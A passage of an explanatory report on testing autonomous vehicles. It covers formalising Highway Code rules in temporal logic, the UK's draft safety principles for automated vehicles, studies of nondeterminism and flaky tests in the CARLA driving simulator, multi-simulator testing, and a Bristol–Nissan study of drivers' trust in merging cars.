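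Most other researchers in this area use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For example, G(at stop sign → F[0,5] stationary) means that whenever the car is at a stop sign, it must come to a standstill within five seconds. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on motorway and intersection rules formalised in 2020 and 2022. People wrote such formulas by hand, but language models can now draft them. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to turn rules from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic. The review also describes a software agent that looks up the regulations relevant to a vehicle's current surroundings, which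 could help choose triggers. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise derives requirements from traffic law to suit the car's current scenario.

Those two GPT models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer translation errors. But the Code doesn't define "too close" as a distance, so a model can only propose one, and reviewers tend to miss mistakes when the formula is fluent and the number plausible. If developers use the same machine translation both to guide the car and to check it, the car would follow any mistranslated rule and the checker would pass it.

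Formal rules can be used to generate tests as well as to check their results. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts from specifications drafted by language models. Signal temporal logic can give the margin by which a run meets or breaks a rule, whereas Bristol's queries give a pass or fail. Against the aggressive threshold, the three CARLA overtakes would score +36.41, +18.31 and −4.39. A test generator can use such a score to tell whether a small change to the scenario has brought the car closer to breaking the rule, even while every run still passes.

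### What British law will ask for

Highway Code checks may soon matter to regulators. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle will need authorisation before it can use British roads without a human monitoring it, and it must be able to travel "safely and legally". The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles to guide authorisation decisions. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, contains a draft of ten principles. The first is that self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code.

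The examples under that principle are speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, which are among the easiest rules to turn into queries. The principles that vehicles should respond to hazards proactively and behave predictably are harder to turn into queries because their wording is imprecise, like "sufficiently clear ahead".

The draft's overall standard is a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport regards this as higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because British deployments will be too small for some time to produce statistically meaningful results, and collision figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests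 of behaviour, and the department accepts evidence from simulation as well as track and road tests.

A failed Highway Code check would not automatically keep a vehicle off the road. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves room for judgement. The Code also mixes law with advice. Its "must" rules restate legal requirements. Breaking a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, though a court can take it into account. The Bristol group translated "should" advice from Rules 162 and 163. A regulator reviewing failed assertions will need to know whether each one comes from a "must" or a "should" rule.

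The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for AVs, at first for pilot services. That could help with overcaution, because examiners already mark learners down for undue hesitation. None of the ten draft principles mentions overcaution, though one respondent to the department's earlier call for evidence warned that very cautious AVs might provoke human drivers into aggressive driving.

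## How repeatable is a driving simulator, and what can people in one tell us?

In most of the Bristol group's work with CARLA, software runs the tests and checks the results. In a study with the car maker Nissan, people drove in the simulator and rated a car that was trying to merge in front of them. Automatic testing needs a simulator that gives the same result each time it runs the same test. A study of drivers can tolerate small differences between runs, but its participants have to react roughly as they would on a road.

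Suppose a simulated AV hits a pedestrian. A developer changes the code and runs the test again, and this time the AV stops. In a repeatable simulator, the change must have made the difference. Without repeatability, the AV might have stopped even with the old code, and the bug may still be there. Coverage also becomes unreliable, because a test that meets an assertion's precondition in one run may not meet it in the next.

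Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues distinguish precision from accuracy in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). Precision is how closely repeated runs agree with each other, and accuracy is how closely their average agrees with the real world. If every simulated car brakes 10% too well, the simulator can be perfectly precise but inaccurate. A deterministic simulator has perfect precision, since the same starting state and actions always give the same output. With any other simulator, testers have to set a tolerance, the most variation they will accept.

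### How identical runs come to differ

CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, which is mainly used for video games. Many times a second, a game engine reads inputs, updates the physics and draws a frame. Each physics update moves the simulated world forward by a time step, dt. Many games set dt to the time the previous frame took, so that the game runs in real time on any computer. A busy computer then takes longer steps, which changes the physics slightly.

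In the simplest scheme, a car moves through each step at the speed it had when the step began. If it brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, it stops after

v²/2a + (v × dt)/2,

where the first term is the correct distance and the second is the error. At 9 metres per second, with braking of 6 m/s², the correct distance is 6.75 metres. Steps of 0.05 seconds give 6.98 metres, and steps of 0.1 seconds give 7.20. Game engines use more refined calculations, but their results can still depend on dt, so testers need to fix it.

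Task scheduling is harder to control. The engine divides its work into threads, and the operating system shares these out among processor cores that other programs are also using. If two threads finish in a different order from last time, the result may change. Even the order in which numbers are added can matter, because computers round their answers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding, though often blamed, produces the same error every time if the order stays the same.

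Route-finding can also vary. CARLA plans pedestrians' routes with A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of places to explore and always takes the most promising one next. If it chose at random between two equally promising places, a pedestrian might pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. The researchers concluded from Unreal's documentation and source code that CARLA should break such ties consistently, unless something outside the simulator changes how it builds the list.

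### Six scenarios, a thousand times each

To measure how much runs differed in practice, Chance and colleagues set up six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, which led to a collision in three of the scenarios. They fixed dt at 0.05 seconds, repeated each scenario 1,000 times and recorded each car's and pedestrian's position every tenth of a second. They also ran other software alongside CARLA to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%.

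They set a tolerance of 1 cm. A metre would be too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag computational noise. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment, which measures how widely the position varied around its average across the runs. They took the largest value in each scenario.

| Road users | Collision | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation, before any collision and at up to 75% load |
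|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | None | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars | Car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | None | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians | None | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians | Pedestrian and pedestrian | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Results exceeded the tolerance at every level of load when a collision involved a car. Scenarios with cars but no collision exceeded it only above 75% load, and pedestrian-only scenarios always stayed well within it.

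The largest deviation, 59 cm, came after a car hit a pedestrian. That car's path began to vary immediately, and the path of the second car, which was not involved in the collision, diverged about five seconds later. Discarding only the first car's data would therefore leave unreliable data about the second.

Stopping each run at the collision and keeping the load at or below 75% brought the maximum down to 0.98 cm, just inside the tolerance. However, testers can then no longer examine what an AV does after a crash, such as whether it swerves into a second car. Other remedies helped less. Unreal's settings for determinism made no significant difference, and tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced the variation by only 2%. Giving the simulator priority over other programs helped considerably at 75% load but did not remove the problem.

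An error of 59 cm would not have changed the verdict on any of the three simulated overtakes, the closest of which missed its threshold by 4.39 metres, but it could easily make the difference between a car clipping a pedestrian and missing them. Smaller errors may matter when pedestrians react to the car, since a pedestrian set to step out when the car is a certain distance away could start a time step late. An AV's driving software could also add variation, but none of the cars in this experiment ran any.

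### Why the average is misleading

In early tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly, and the other three were off by more than about 10 cm. Three errors of 10 cm average only 0.03 cm over all the runs, but any one of them could make a car appear to miss a pedestrian it should have hit, so the researchers reported the maximum error. They also used 1,000 repeats because such runs are rare. If three runs in every thousand go wrong, a batch of 100 has a 74% chance of containing none of them (0.997¹⁰⁰).

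Their maximum only partly solves this problem. It is the largest standard deviation for any road user at any moment, but each standard deviation is calculated over all the runs, which dilutes rare errors. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm away from the rest, the standard deviation is only about 0.55 cm, and the scenario passes. A standard deviation of 0.98 cm could come from a single run in 1,000 that was 31 cm away from the others. Testers who want to catch every bad run should also record the largest distance between any one run and the average.

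The numbers apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, so Chance and colleagues also set out a five-stage method for checking any simulator:

1. Design the experiment: include every type of road user, with and without collisions, and set a tolerance that suits the checks.
2. Fix the simulator's settings, including the time step, the random seeds and the software version.
3. Control the computer: test its memory, vary the load and manage competing programs.
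4. Run the tests, increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until the maximum is trustworthy, and log positions and load.
5. Find the largest deviation in each experiment, and identify which causes need to be controlled or avoided.

### Unstable tests in newer simulators

CARLA 0.9.6 is now old, but later work has found similar problems. Software engineers call a test flaky if it gives different results when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky tests were common in driving simulation. They also trained classifiers to spot them from a few runs.

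For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a neural-network driving system through 220 standard scenarios in CARLA 0.9.15, ten times each. In 96 of them (43.6%), the violations differed between runs. Their earlier workshop paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), put the figure at over 31%. The definition of flakiness is strict, since a scenario counts as flaky if the car has one collision in one run and two in another, even though it fails both times.

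Some of the differences were large. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated ahead of the car under test before cutting in, which caused a severe collision. In another run, the neighbouring car was still behind when it moved across, and the car under test recovered from a milder collision and finished its route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different sets of violations.

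In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The driving software and scenarios also differed, so the simulator may not account for the whole gap.

Studies differ on when repeated runs begin to diverge. Osikowicz and colleagues found differences within the first three sets of sensor readings in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, and concluded that the main cause was the way CARLA sets up a scenario. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found a pattern much more like Bristol's when they ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then split into two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for violations. The findings may differ because Osikowicz and colleagues compared all the sensor data, including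 camera images, and so would have counted differences too small to affect the driving.

The driving software can cause variation too. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs with the same setup differed even without simulated sensor noise. This was partly because the software's components ran without waiting for each other and partly because the car's motion controller used a non-deterministic solver, so fixing the simulator alone would not have made the tests repeatable.

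Detailed simulation can be repeatable. Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator, and repeated runs on their computer matched bit for bit. For CARLA, they treat each run as one sample and report results with margins of uncertainty. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs can still miss a rare failure, since one that happens in a tenth of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing.

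### Using several simulators

A failure can repeat perfectly and still be caused by the simulator. One way to check is to run the same test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which generates tests by running each road in two simulators and searching for roads on which the car leaves its lane in both. The researchers then repeated a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time.

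On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier two-simulator method and 47% for testing in one simulator. Part of the advantage comes from how failures were validated, because those found in one simulator had to recur in two others, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one. The choice of simulators also mattered. The pair with the highest share of valid failures for two of the three lane-keeping systems (up to 99%) had the lowest share for the third (25%).

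Running every test in two simulators takes a long time, so Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, trained a classifier to predict when a fast, simple simulator would agree with a slow, detailed one. Tests go to the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement and to the detailed one otherwise. The two kinds of simulator agreed on 79% of scenarios for one driving system and 62% for another, but mostly on passes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

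SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. But when the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 16–20% failed in the detailed one. SimFusion is therefore better for finding faults than for showing that a car has none. "Confirmed" means only that the detailed simulator reported a failure. Two simulators can model tyres or pedestrians in the same unrealistic way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test on a track.

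### Twenty-five drivers and a merging car

Accuracy is the main concern when the simulator is used to study people. The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory's *Driving Simulation Research* describes the lab's work with Nissan as an attempt to find out how an AV can gain other road users' trust. Akinobu Goto, of Nissan and the University of Bristol, ran the first experiment with Kerstin Eder. They recruited 25 licensed drivers aged 21 to 65 from the university community, who drove in CARLA with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals (Goto and Eder, 2023, *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?*).

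Each participant drove in slow traffic, 10 metres behind another car, at 4.4 metres per second (about 10 mph). A third car approached from the left, matched the leading car's speed and indicated. The third car moved across if the participant made room, and otherwise slowed near the end of its lane and merged behind the participant.

The merging car behaved in one of six ways. It indicated when it was close to the participant's car, midway between that car and the leading car, or close to the leading car. In the last position it had to drop back to open a safe gap, so it waited one or three seconds and then braked either gently (0.5 m/s²) or hard (2.0 m/s²). Participants experienced each behaviour with merging sections of 100 and 200 metres, which made 12 scenarios in random order. After each scenario, they rated the car's behaviour, including how much they trusted it on a scale from 0 to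 10.

Gentle braking scored higher than hard braking for both cooperativeness and trust. The paper reports p-values of 0.005 and 0.013 with 24 degrees of freedom, as expected for 25 people. However, its test statistics would then give p-values of about 0.009 and 0.018, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. The printed p-values match 99 degrees of freedom, as if four comparisons from each of 25 people were 100 independent comparisons. If the test statistics were also calculated that way, the safest check would be to average each person's ratings before rerunning the test.

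The merging car's position alone had no significant effect on participants' questionnaire answers about trust (p = 0.355) or how clearly they understood the car's intentions (p = 0.886). But it did affect their behaviour, which the questionnaire alone would not have shown. Merging failed significantly more often when the car indicated from close beside the participant than when it was close to the leading car.

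Drivers rated hard braking no better when the merging section was shorter, although Goto and Eder had expected them to tolerate it more when the merging car was running out of road. On the shorter section, drivers trusted gentle braking less, whether the car waited one second or three before braking. Gentle braking takes longer. A car needs four seconds to drop back 4 metres at 0.5 m/s², but only two seconds at 2.0 m/s². Even with 200 metres available, people trusted a gently braking car less if it waited three seconds before braking. For urgent merges, Goto and Eder recommend indicating from the middle position, where the car can open a gap without braking, and moving across as soon as there is room.

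Goto and Eder chose a simulator because driving real cars so close together is risky and hard to repeat consistently. They caution that people in virtual reality don't feel the car's motion and may not find a late merge as urgent as they would on a road, so the results need testing with real vehicles. Participants' driving experience was also mainly British, and drivers elsewhere may have different expectations about who should give way and how quickly.
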